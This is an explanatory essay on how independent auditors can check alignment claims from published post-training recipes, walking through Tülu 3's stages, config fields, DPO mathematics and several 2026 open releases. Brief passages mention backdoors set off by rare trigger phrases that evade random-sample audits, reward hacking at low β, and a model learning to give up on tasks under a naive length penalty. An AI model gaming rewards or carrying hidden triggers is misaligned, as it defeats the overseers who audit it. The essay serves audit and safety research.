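# What independent auditors can verify about a model's alignment from its published post-training recipe

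## What a post-training recipe is and what an alignment audit asks

A language model starts as a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous sample of writing. Post-training is all the training that follows, and developers use it to shape the model's behaviour, such as how it answers questions and what it refuses to do. A recipe is the published code, settings and written procedure for that training. Many developers release a recipe together with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished network) but keep some or all of the training data private. This private data can include prompts, example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, grading rubrics and the outputs of other models used as teachers. An outside auditor has to check the developer's claims about the model's behaviour without it.

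The chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models are an example. In the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release the weights, the training software, the recipes and all data "for which we hold redistribution rights", which leaves out any data it can't redistribute. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* has scripts for each main stage in training a model with 120.6 billion parameters. Anyone with a large enough cluster can run them, but they use only the open part of the data. NVIDIA warns that the results will differ from its reported benchmarks, because the model behind those benchmarks was also trained on proprietary data. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, the default settings name a dataset, "ultra3-sft-data:latest", which *Stage 1*, NVIDIA's page on that part of the training, describes as externally prepared. NVIDIA provides a script that fills this slot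 with an open blend of data, but the settings file doesn't show whether that blend matches what the released model was trained on.

### The stages of post-training in Tülu 3

The easiest place to see what the stages do is Tülu 3, an older model whose post-training data anyone can download. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in November 2024. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published its prompts, answers, code, settings and evaluation tools, along with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each stage (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*). Meta has not published the data behind Llama 3.1, so the openness covers only the post-training.

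Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, adjusting the weights to make the model more likely to produce each answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts. People wrote some of the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the others. About 111,000 of the prompts concerned safety or requests the model should decline.

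Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the SFT model and trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024), the public announcement, gives the procedure for making the pairs. Several models, including the SFT model itself, answered each prompt. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. Training then worked with a shift s for each answer y, which measures how far the model has moved towards that answer since the stage began:

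$$s(y) = \frac{\log p(y) - \log q(y)}{\text{length of } y}$$

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, given the prompt, and q(y) is the probability that a frozen earlier copy assigns to it. With y_c for the preferred answer and y_r for the rejected one, training maximised the average, over all pairs, of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\, s(y_c) - s(y_r) \,]\big)$$

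where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity grows when the shift towards the preferred answer exceeds the shift towards the rejected one by a wider margin. Nothing in either formula depends on what made the answer better. Both are the same for pairs that favour candour and for pairs that favour flattery, so an auditor who has the DPO code without the pairs knows how strongly the developer pushed and does not know in which direction.

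The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or instructions to write exactly three paragraphs. The model writes an answer, the program checks it, and a correct answer earns a fixed reward. The checking program contains much of the developer's standard for a good answer, and an outsider can read it. Ai2 reported gains over the DPO model of up to 3.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and smaller gains on two other tests.

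Lambert and colleagues scored each checkpoint on an average of six safety tests, where higher is better:

| Stage | What it consumes | What training favours | Safety, 8 billion parameters | Safety, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with example answers | Imitating the example | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| DPO | Roughly 350,000 preference pairs | The answer marked better | 87.2 | 89.0 |
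| RLVR | Prompts with checkable answers | Answers that pass the check | 85.5 | 88.3 |

Safety fell at each step in both models, while the average over all tests rose or held steady. In the 405-billion-parameter version, safety fell after DPO and then partly recovered. The scores do not explain the decline. The absence of harmlessness from GPT-4o's four criteria may have contributed, though the preference data did include safety prompts. The table shows that stages designed for other purposes can change a model's safety, and an outsider can see which stages changed it only if the developer releases the intermediate checkpoints.

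Lambert and colleagues also repeated the SFT stage of the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety datasets. The safety average dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed. When they instead removed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, safety rose to 95.2. If the data had been private, a reader with only the training script would have had little warning of the 18-point drop.

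### The parts of a recipe

Data is one of several parts of a recipe. In any of them, a developer can make an alignment choice, which is a training decision that affects which behaviours the model favours or refuses.

Training code works by reducing a number called the loss, and programmers have to decide how to average it. Suppose a batch holds two answers with n₁ and n₂ tokens and total losses l₁ and l₂. The code can compute (l₁ + l₂)/(n₁ + n₂), which gives every token equal weight, or the average of l₁/n₁ and l₂/n₂, which gives every answer equal weight. If one answer is a refusal of 20 tokens and the other has 1,980 tokens, the refusal gets one per cent of the weight under the first method and half under the second. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used software library switched from one method to the other depending on how it split up a batch, and they changed their code to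 prevent this. NVIDIA's *Stage 1* for Nemotron 3 Super describes an SFT stage that deliberately switches from the token average to the per-answer average so that long outputs dominate less.

The configuration files, or configs, hold the numbers that the code reads when it runs. Most are technical, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Others affect the model's behaviour more visibly. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a guide to that model's reinforcement learning, lists a penalty on answer length with a coefficient of 0.15 in the first phase and 0.08 in the second.

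When no program can check an answer, developers use another model to grade it, either a reward model trained to score or compare answers or a general-purpose model acting as a judge. The Ultra guide names a reward model that compares answers in pairs and a separate, much smaller judge for content safety. A judge also needs a prompt that states the grading criteria, and the prompt can matter as much as the judge. The Tülu 3 recipe includes the four criteria GPT-4o used; without them, a reader would know which model graded the answers but not what it counted as good.

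The chat template is the pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on an early version of their SFT data and got average scores between 51.6 and 53.0. The differences are small, but an auditor who uses the wrong template is testing the model in a format it wasn't trained on.

Developers also choose which checkpoint to keep. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed (the number that initializes the random parts of training). The runs averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. An auditor who repeated the stage once with only the seed changed could easily score two points lower, and that gap would not be evidence that the published recipe is false.

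The last part of the recipe is the evaluations, which guide all the other choices. Ai2's team split them into a development set, which they consulted while building the model, and an unseen set, which they did not look at until the end. The unseen set covered every skill except safety. The safety scores in the table above therefore come from tests the team used to guide development, so they may somewhat overstate the model's safety.

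Releases in 2026 rarely document all of this in equal detail. The page on Super's SFT data lists 100,000 samples for programming graphics chips and 96,500 for database queries. The same list describes the topics covered by the safety data but doesn't give a sample count.

### Specialist teachers

Tülu 3 ran its training stages one after another, but by 2026 many large developers no longer did this. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the three steps of OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to recipes in which a developer trains many specialist models and merges them into one. Lambert and Timbers see multi-teacher on-policy distillation spreading. In this method, a developer first trains a set of teachers, each on one domain such as mathematics or software engineering. A student model then writes its own answer to a prompt, and at every token training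 pulls the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher for that domain.

Lambert and Timbers give practical reasons for the shift. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and computer tasks in one run eventually improves some abilities while weakening others, and separate teams can train specialists in parallel. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scaled it to more than ten teachers. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) also names OpenAI's latest GPT models as using it. Other developers use different methods. Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, one for helpfulness and safety, and according to Lambert and Timbers merged them through SFT on the specialists' written reasoning.

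Much of the alignment training may happen in a model that is never released, which makes an auditor's work harder. One of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers specialises in following instructions, abstaining and refusing. NVIDIA released the finished Ultra, but the *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* states that the teacher checkpoints are not public, and neither is the intermediate student used in the second round of distillation, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the whole chain. NVIDIA did publish reinforcement-learning data for several stages, including a file for the refusal teacher. An outsider with enough hardware could use it to train a stand-in for that teacher, but how closely the stand-in would resemble the original is uncertain.

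### What an auditor is asking

"Alignment" has many meanings in the AI literature, but auditors can work with a narrow one, in which a model is aligned to the extent that its behaviour matches a stated intention. If a developer writes that its model should refuse to help with weapons but should not refuse harmless questions, an auditor can check whether the model does both. A model can meet this definition even if the intention is bad, so one that flatters its users would count as aligned if its developer had said that was the aim. If the developer has stated no intention, the auditor has nothing to compare the behaviour with.

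In an independent audit, a third party checks a developer's claim against evidence that the developer does not control. Downloaded weights meet this standard because the developer cannot alter what they do on the auditor's machine, while a benchmark score in the developer's own technical report does not. A recipe only partly meets this standard. Anyone can read it, but the developer decided what went into it, and publishing a settings file does not show that the file produced the released weights. How much confidence an audit can offer depends heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see, which can include much more than the public release.

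In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges for research artifacts, adopted definitions under which a reproduction is a result that another team obtains using at least some of the original team's artifacts, and a replication is one obtained without them. By that standard, a team that ran the Super scripts and got NVIDIA's scores would have reproduced them, but NVIDIA has said that the open data will not give those scores.

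When the data stays private, how much an outsider can establish about a model's alignment from its recipe depends on the claim. Reading a settings file can partly confirm that a developer penalised long answers, but it does very little to show that a model has no hidden goal.

People who build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have the most at stake. A hospital that installs one takes on its behaviour, including any that came from data the hospital cannot inspect. Requiring developers to document training does regulators little good if nobody can test the documents against the model. Researchers need to know whether a method or an unpublished dataset produced the behaviour they are studying, and repeating the work to find out is getting harder. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of the computing used by Anthropic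 and OpenAI together rose from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026. Ai2 ran the SFT stage of its smallest Tülu 3 model on 32 graphics processors in six hours. The default settings for the same stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra call for 3,072 processors. Most university groups could not borrow that many, so they could not repeat the stage at those settings even if NVIDIA released every file.

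## Deciding which claims to check and listing what was released

An auditor cannot test the claim "this model is aligned" as it stands. Developers usually make several narrower claims at once, which the auditor has to separate. For example, a developer might write, "We penalised long answers during training. The weights we released came out of the recipe we published. Our safety data taught the model to decline requests for help with weapons, it declines 98 per cent of them, and it has no hidden goals." That passage makes five claims, and each needs different evidence.

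### Five kinds of claim

The statement about long answers is a design claim, a claim that the developer used a stated method, setting or reward. Beam, an open-weight model that the startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, provides a real example. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, told Marshall that if a team applies such a penalty naively, the model learns not to solve the task, because giving up takes fewer tokens than working. Antonoglou addressed this with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Reflection reports more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. The reward code and settings would show how large the penalty was, and the training logs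 would show that Reflection ran them. An auditor could check all of this without seeing any private prompts. Measuring the length of Beam's answers would not be enough, since short example answers in SFT could also make them short. Design claims about data are harder to check. If a developer says that its graders preferred honest answers to flattering ones, the auditor needs to see some of the pairs of answers they compared.

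An origin claim is a claim that the published recipe produced the released weights. The most direct check is to repeat the training from the same starting weights and compare the results, but this requires the private training data. Without that data, an auditor can still compare the released model's architecture and parameter count with the published settings. A mismatch would count heavily against the developer, but a match would prove little because many different training runs produce models with the same architecture and parameter count.

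Cause claims attribute a particular behaviour to a particular stage or dataset. To test one about a dataset, the auditor needs the dataset to train the model with and without it, as Lambert and colleagues did when they removed the safety data from Tülu 3. Testing a claim about a whole stage requires only the checkpoints from before and after it. *MiniCPM5-1B*, a small open-weight model, is available for download as three checkpoints: the base model, an SFT-only version, and the final version after reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Anyone can count refusals in the last two and attribute the difference to the training in between, but not to reinforcement learning or distillation alone, or to particular prompts.

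It is easy to claim more about causes than the evidence allows, so an auditor could usefully write out, for every claim, both the conclusion the evidence supports and the tempting one it doesn't. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a family of models whose training reserved a fixed share of every batch for material such as code and Indian-language text. The models' predictions in those areas improved. Shravan concludes that the models learned those areas, but not that the reserved share alone caused it, because there was no comparison run without the reserve.

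A behaviour claim concerns what the finished model does, such as how often it declines requests for help with weapons. To check one, the auditor needs the weights and a set of test prompts, but no private data. Fresh prompts are better than a public test, because the developer may have trained on the public test. The claim also has to specify what the developer tested. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, by the organisation's president, Mark Surman, presents a framework for describing openness whose creators argue that nobody can assess safety from the model alone, because the safeguards and moderation around it also affect the risk. If a developer measured a 98 per cent refusal rate with a content filter on, a hospital that runs the downloaded weights without the filter may get a different figure.

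The hardest to check is an absence claim: that the model has no hidden goal, no backdoor (a harmful behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) and no undisclosed bias. Some arithmetic shows how it differs from a behaviour claim. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of some population of prompts, and an auditor draws n of them at random. The probability of seeing no misbehaviour is

$$(1-p)^n$$

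which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean results, then, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate in that population is below about 0.1 per cent. This is a good result for a behaviour claim. It offers almost no protection against a backdoor that opens on one odd phrase, because the phrase will practically never turn up in a random sample. The private data would help, since the auditor could search it for strange examples, but the auditor would have to recognise them, and the developer would have to hand over everything. An honest report on an absence claim therefore lists the searches the auditor made and the kinds of problem each one could have found.

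### Listing what the developer released

After separating the claims, the auditor needs to find out what evidence is available. Developers' labels for their releases are a poor guide to this. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence calls its model *K2-V2* (2025) "360-open". NVIDIA's model page *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) describes Nemotron as a family with open weights, training data and recipes. That fits the family, but NVIDIA kept some of the data for its Nemotron 3 models private, so an auditor can't tell from the description which of Lightning's training examples are available. A companion page, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*, lists synthetic code, mathematics, science and tool use among the subjects of the model's SFT stage. This list is a start, but an auditor can't check individual training examples against it.

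Several organisations now grade the openness of releases part by part. The European Open Source AI Index places Meta's Llama near the closed end of its scale and Ai2's OLMo much closer to the open end. The analyst firm RedMonk compares two other schemes, the Model Openness Framework and a simpler one from the G7 governments. The first grades 17 components, and the second has four tiers based on weights, deployment code, training code, training data and use restrictions. These schemes are useful for comparing releases, but an alignment audit needs finer detail than the G7's single entry for training data, because a developer could publish trillions of tokens of web text and withhold every preference pair.

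Auditors also need to check what a developer means by "recipe." *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the recipes released with Beam's weights as code templates for fine-tuning the model. A company could use them to make Beam better at the company's own programming work, and Reflection added tools for measuring how such changes affect Beam's abilities and safety guardrails. The templates and tools all start from the finished model. Deutscher's list of released items includes neither Beam's training data nor the code for the reinforcement learning with the length penalty. An auditor who runs the templates will learn how Beam responds to more training, but almost nothing about the training that produced it.

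Marin, an open-development project run by the non-profit-funded lab Open Athena, is close to the opposite case. It released a model called Snowball in October 2026, and Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord. The team trained more than 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and design decisions behind each. The released version descends from 14 of them, linked by SFT, RLVR, a preference method and model merging (combining the weights of several models into one). Most of the checkpoints got worse on at least one benchmark, which an ordinary release would not reveal. This record is valuable evidence for an auditor, who can see what the team gave up when it chose one version over another. Discord is a poor archive, so an auditor would want to save the relevant discussions early.

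Marin also published its evaluation rules, so outsiders can check its claims about quality. Feuer says Snowball performs at the level of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Across the project's benchmarks, Snowball's average rank was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better. The team's statistical test required a difference of 4.14 to count two models as different, so the result is consistent with Feuer's claim but would not support a claim that Snowball is better.

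Shravan's largest model, LightningLM 120B, has 118.67 billion parameters. Shravan's group at The School of AI in Bengaluru trained it on a single machine with eight graphics processors by repeatedly growing a smaller trained model into a larger one. Shravan gives an unusually frank list of what outsiders can reproduce from the release, including the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), each growth step with its settings, and the sequence of training runs. Full retraining is also possible in principle, but users have to supply their own raw data, computing power and storage, which would make it a substitute-data re-run in audit terms.

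The inventory also grades the evidence for each major claim. The highest grade goes to claims that outsiders can reproduce from released code and models. Next are claims they can read from a released checkpoint, then claims that rest on saved logs, claims recorded only in transcripts of training sessions, and finally claims that rest on memory alone. These grades are more useful to an auditor than a general promise of transparency, but they measure how well Shravan's group kept its records rather than what outsiders can verify. For example, the grade for the model's final training loss is based on saved logs, which Shravan counts as internal evidence.

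Planning documents for the 9-billion-parameter model mention batches of 128 samples, but the production run used 56. An error during that run also raised the reserved share of the data to about 57 per cent, until someone corrected it at step 37,179. The group kept no lasting record of which source each batch came from, so it can no longer reconstruct the exact mixture. Data may be unavailable to auditors because the developer chose to withhold it or because part of the record no longer exists.

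LightningLM's last training run matters most for alignment. It trained the 120B model only on answers, with the prompts masked. Shravan acknowledges that this is an SFT objective, but describes the models as base models and leaves post-training out of the paper's scope. The public list contains no 120B checkpoint from before that run, so outsiders can't compare the weights to see what it changed. They also lack the run's data.

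The table below lists seven releases. "Unclear" means that the published descriptions discussed so far don't settle the point, so an auditor would need to ask the developer. The chat template has no column because developers normally release it with the weights.

| Release | Post-training data | Training code and settings | Rewards and graders | Checkpoints | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
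| Tülu 3 | Public | Public | Criteria and checking programs public; the judge, GPT-4o, is closed | One from each stage | Tools public |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Part public | Public | Reward model and safety judge named | Final; teachers withheld | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Promised for the family; extent unclear | Promised for the family; extent unclear | Unclear | Final, in more than one precision | Unclear |
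| Marin Snowball | Public | Public | Not itemised | 14-model lineage documented | Rules public |
| LightningLM 120B | Withheld | Public | None in the last run | Final, plus three smaller models | Loss figures only |
| Beam | None listed | Templates for customising the finished model | Length penalty described in words | Final, in more than one precision | Tools for testing customised versions |
| MiniCPM5-1B | Unclear | Guides to fine-tuning | Unclear | Base, SFT-only and final | Unclear |

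Counting the public entries in each row would be a poor way to rank these releases, because different claims require different materials to test. LightningLM has far more documentation than MiniCPM5-1B, but of the two, only MiniCPM5-1B lets an outsider measure how later training changed its refusal rate. Auditors can test claims about behaviour as well on Beam as on any other model here, since those tests need only the weights. They can test claims about the effect of a particular dataset for Tülu 3, Snowball and the public part of the Nemotron 3 Ultra data.

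An inventory also needs a date, because developers edit model pages and replace files. For this reason, Shravan recorded the exact revision of each public repository on 3 June 2026. An auditor should do the same and keep a copy of the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

### The Open Source Initiative's data requirement

The best-known standard for what a release should contain comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of a separate definition for AI. To meet it, a developer has to release the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish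 the data itself, but the description has to cover all of it, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer also has to state where others can get the data that is public or for sale.

Supporters of the definition think that requiring developers to publish full datasets would exclude too many worthwhile projects. Mozilla welcomed the definition partly because it recognises that sharing full datasets can be difficult and does not disqualify otherwise open projects for withholding them. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A rule requiring publication would penalise the broadcaster for honouring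 its agreement with those communities. Some large models could also meet the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *2024 end-of-year review* names BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon as models that would pass if their developers changed the licence.

Opponents reply that training data is to a model roughly what source code is to a program, and that nobody can properly study or modify a system without it. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) makes a related complaint that if the data, method and training code stay closed, open weights are a gift that a company can withdraw, and a community cannot safely build on them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also argues, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, that weights alone do not give people the access they need to study and modify a system. The disagreement is over whether a description of the data is enough, and the G7's tiers avoid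 it by putting "Open Source AI with Open Data" above plain "Open Source AI". The OSI has reopened the discussion with *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), which announced a series of meetings about the definition's future.

For an audit, the opponents have the better argument on most claims about training, because an outsider cannot check a developer's description of private data against the data itself. The "substantially equivalent" test is also expensive to apply, since the only sure way to find out whether a description is good enough is to build the system. Data information would still be a large improvement on what most auditors get. The instructions a company gave its labellers would show what it meant by a better answer, though not whether the labellers followed them, and an auditor could use them to build a more faithful substitute dataset.

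In practice, few prominent developers provide even the description. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI's definition asks for. This fits the table above, but it is unclear how strictly Mozilla judged the data requirement. The ten criteria printed with the finding, such as free redistribution and a technology-neutral licence, come from the OSI's older definition for software and do not mention data. In the same publication, Krikorian praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. Either that model was not among the sixteen or Mozilla's analysts held it to a stricter standard than Krikorian did. The finding is good evidence about prominent releases as a group, but an auditor should confirm that a particular model was one of the sixteen before applying the finding to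 it.

### Why developers withhold post-training data

Sometimes the developer does not have the right to publish its training data. Feuer writes that other new labs have bought closed datasets from brokers, and a buyer may have paid only for the right to train on the material, not to pass it on. NVIDIA has promised to release the data for which it holds redistribution rights, which implies that it lacks those rights for some of its data. Copyright can also prevent release, because publishing a dataset means distributing copies of everything in it. A developer may be confident that it can lawfully train on a text and still have no right to republish it.

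Privacy is a separate obstacle. Records of real conversations with chatbots can contain names, health details and other personal information, which is difficult to remove completely from a large collection. Competition is another obstacle, because good post-training data is expensive and a company that publishes it lets rivals use it for free. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the construction of the training data out of its GPT-4 report.

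An auditor should ask which reason applies to which dataset. A developer worried about competitors might let an auditor inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement, but a contract with a broker might forbid even that. If the developer gives one general reason for withholding everything, the auditor can ask about material to which that reason doesn't apply, such as a grading rubric that the developer's own staff wrote and that contains no personal information.

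*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026), an essay published by Open Athena, gives a deeper reason for the high price of this data. Developers could build base models from a huge public store of text that people had written for other purposes, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and the archived web. Hall argues that post-training has no equivalent because it uses tasks instead of documents. A reinforcement learning task needs a world to act in, an intention to satisfy, tools and a grader to judge the result. People perform countless tasks every day, but they rarely leave a record from which someone else could recreate the situation.

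Software is the main exception, since programmers routinely save old versions of their code along with tests and descriptions of problems. Even there, few of these records are usable. Hall describes the making of SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which a model has to fix real faults in software. Its creators began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had both a recorded problem and a test that could grade a solution. After the creators discarded those that would not run, 2,294 remained, or about 2.5 per cent of the original changes. OpenAI later hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of these, and they flagged more than two thirds for removal. A set of 500 remained after the review, and a later audit found faults in roughly a sixth of those.

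Open Athena builds open models and would gain from a public store of tasks, so Hall has an interest in the conclusion. The SWE-bench figures still support the point about cost, and other open developers report similar shortages. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* lists training frameworks, practice environments and evaluations among the areas where open projects trail the leading labs' private systems.

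Hall's argument applies best to data that teaches a model to do long pieces of work. Much of the data that shapes refusals and manners is simpler, such as the example answers in SFT and the preference pairs in DPO. Ai2 and NVIDIA have both published some of their data of this kind. A developer may have a good reason to withhold its safety data, but the reason is probably not that human work is hard to turn into repeatable tasks.

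## Reading the configs and code

Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* is a good place for an auditor to learn to read training configs and code, because it gives the commands used to train the Tülu 3 models. Each command runs a script from open-instruct, Ai2's public post-training code, with a few dozen settings. Ai2 describes most of the commands as "(almost) the exact command" behind the released model and doesn't explain the "almost". Because the Tülu 3 data is also public, an auditor can read it and see how much they would have missed with only the commands.

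### The Tülu 3 commands field by field

The table covers the settings for the 8-billion-parameter model that bear on its alignment.

| Field and value | What an auditor learns | What stays unknown if the data is private |
|---|---|---|
| SFT dataset: `tulu-3-sft-mixture`, weight 1.0 | Ai2 used all of one mixture | The topics, their shares and the content of the answers |
| DPO dataset: `llama-3.1-tulu-3-8b-preference-mixture`, weight 1.0 | The 8B model had its own set of pairs | Which kinds of answer the grader preferred |
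| DPO loss: `dpo_norm` | The code divides each answer's shift by its length | Whether preferred answers tended to be longer |
| DPO β: 5 | How strongly the loss responds to each pair | The direction of the push |
| RLVR dataset: `RLVR-GSM-MATH-IF-Mixed-Constraints` | The subjects: mathematics and instruction-following | Whether any prompt asks for something harmful, and whether the answer keys are right |
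| Reward: checking program on, reward model multiplied by 0.0 | Only the program's verdict counts as a correct answer | Which prompts the model earned rewards on |
| Stopping rule: penalty of −10 for an answer with no end marker, limit of 2,048 tokens | The model loses heavily for failing to finish | How often this happened, and on which prompts |
| RLVR β: 0.05 | How much the training penalises moving away from the DPO model | What the reward favoured on each prompt |
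| Chat template: `tulu` in RLVR, none named in SFT | The format for RLVR prompts | Whether the SFT examples contained anything unusual in that format |
| System prompt: no field | Very little | Whether the examples contained one |

The dataset weights are easy to misread. A weight of 1.0 means the script uses the whole dataset. It doesn't show how much of the training concerned any topic, which depends on what is inside the mixture. The safety prompts do not appear in the SFT command, although they had a large effect on the model's safety scores. The command for the 70B model's DPO stage gives no weight for the dataset, and a reader has to check the code to see what the script does in that case.

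The 405B commands are harder to interpret. The DPO stage uses a dataset called "405b_preference_mix" from an account for development work, and RLVR starts from a folder on Ai2's own storage called "405b_dpo_v4". These may well be the public dataset and checkpoint under other names, but an auditor can't confirm that from the commands. An auditor can tell from the dataset names that the 405B model's RLVR stage used only mathematics problems.

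A setting of zero can also mislead, because a reward model with zero weight may still influence training. The RLVR command loads a reward model trained on the preference pairs and multiplies its score by 0.0. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a value model, a second network that estimates how much reward an answer will earn. Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* mentions that an earlier PPO run, for OLMo 2, used a general reward model to initialise this network. If the Tülu 3 script did the same, the graders' preferences could have indirectly affected RLVR.

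None of the commands has a field for a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model may still have trained with one, because system prompts can be part of the training examples and a chat template can insert a default. Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, the download page for a later model, covers the default system message in its chat template section. An auditor should check the template file and test the model with and without the default.

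Length limits also affect what the model learns. The DPO script accepts at most 2,048 tokens per example. Whether it shortens longer examples or drops them, the model never learns from the end of a very long answer, where a writer might put a warning or a correction.

Comparing the commands with the developer's paper takes little effort and sometimes turns up a mismatch. The 8B model's DPO command uses eight processors, one example per processor at a time and 16 accumulation steps, for a batch size of 8 × 1 × 16 = 128. A user of the code pointed out that the paper gives 32 and asked which to follow.

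### One config, two opposite models

A reader who has the DPO code without the pairs doesn't know which way the developer pushed the model. A standard result makes this exact. Reinforcement learning on language models often maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the usual objective, which for a single prompt x is

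$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen starting model, and r(x,y) is the reward for answer y. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Writing out both terms and collecting them gives

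$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of the fraction doesn't sum to one over all answers, but dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that and only adds a constant to the objective. The sum is then itself a KL divergence. Since a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions match, the best possible model is

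$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}{\pi^*(\text{comply})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}{\pi_0(\text{comply})} \times e^{(r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 0.1, the starting model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and refusing earns 0.3 more reward. The odds of refusing become e³, or about 20 to 1. If complying earns 0.3 more instead, the odds reverse. The config is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell the two models apart by reading it.

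In preference training, the gap in reward comes from the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO uses a closed-form relationship between the optimal model and the preference data, which removes the need for a separate reward model. The method assumes that a grader prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 57 per cent. So if graders preferred the refusal in 57 of every 100 comparisons, fully trained DPO with β at 0.1 would produce a model that refuses 20 times as often as it complies. If they preferred it in 43 of 100, the model would comply 20 times as often as it refuses. A slight change in the graders' instructions could shift their preferences by that much. Real datasets usually have only one label for each pair, in which case the formula has no finite optimum.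 The labels still determine which answer the model moves towards, but the learning rate and number of steps determine how far it moves.

A serious developer probably wouldn't train its model to comply with dangerous requests on purpose, but an auditor who assumes this is relying on trust in the developer, not on anything in the config. It could also happen by accident, because a grader who looks only for helpfulness may mark down refusals that the developer wanted to keep.

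The result also depends on the starting model. If that model refused 99 times for each time it complied, a gap of 0.3 in favour of complying would still leave it refusing about five times for each time it complied. An auditor can measure the starting odds if the developer releases the checkpoint from before the stage, as Ai2 did.

#### What β does reveal

A smaller β lets the same reward move the model further. At the 0.05 in the 8B model's RLVR command, a gap of 0.3 would give odds of about 400 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for reinforcement learning and warns that too low a value leads to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Too high a value leaves the model stuck at its SFT behaviour.

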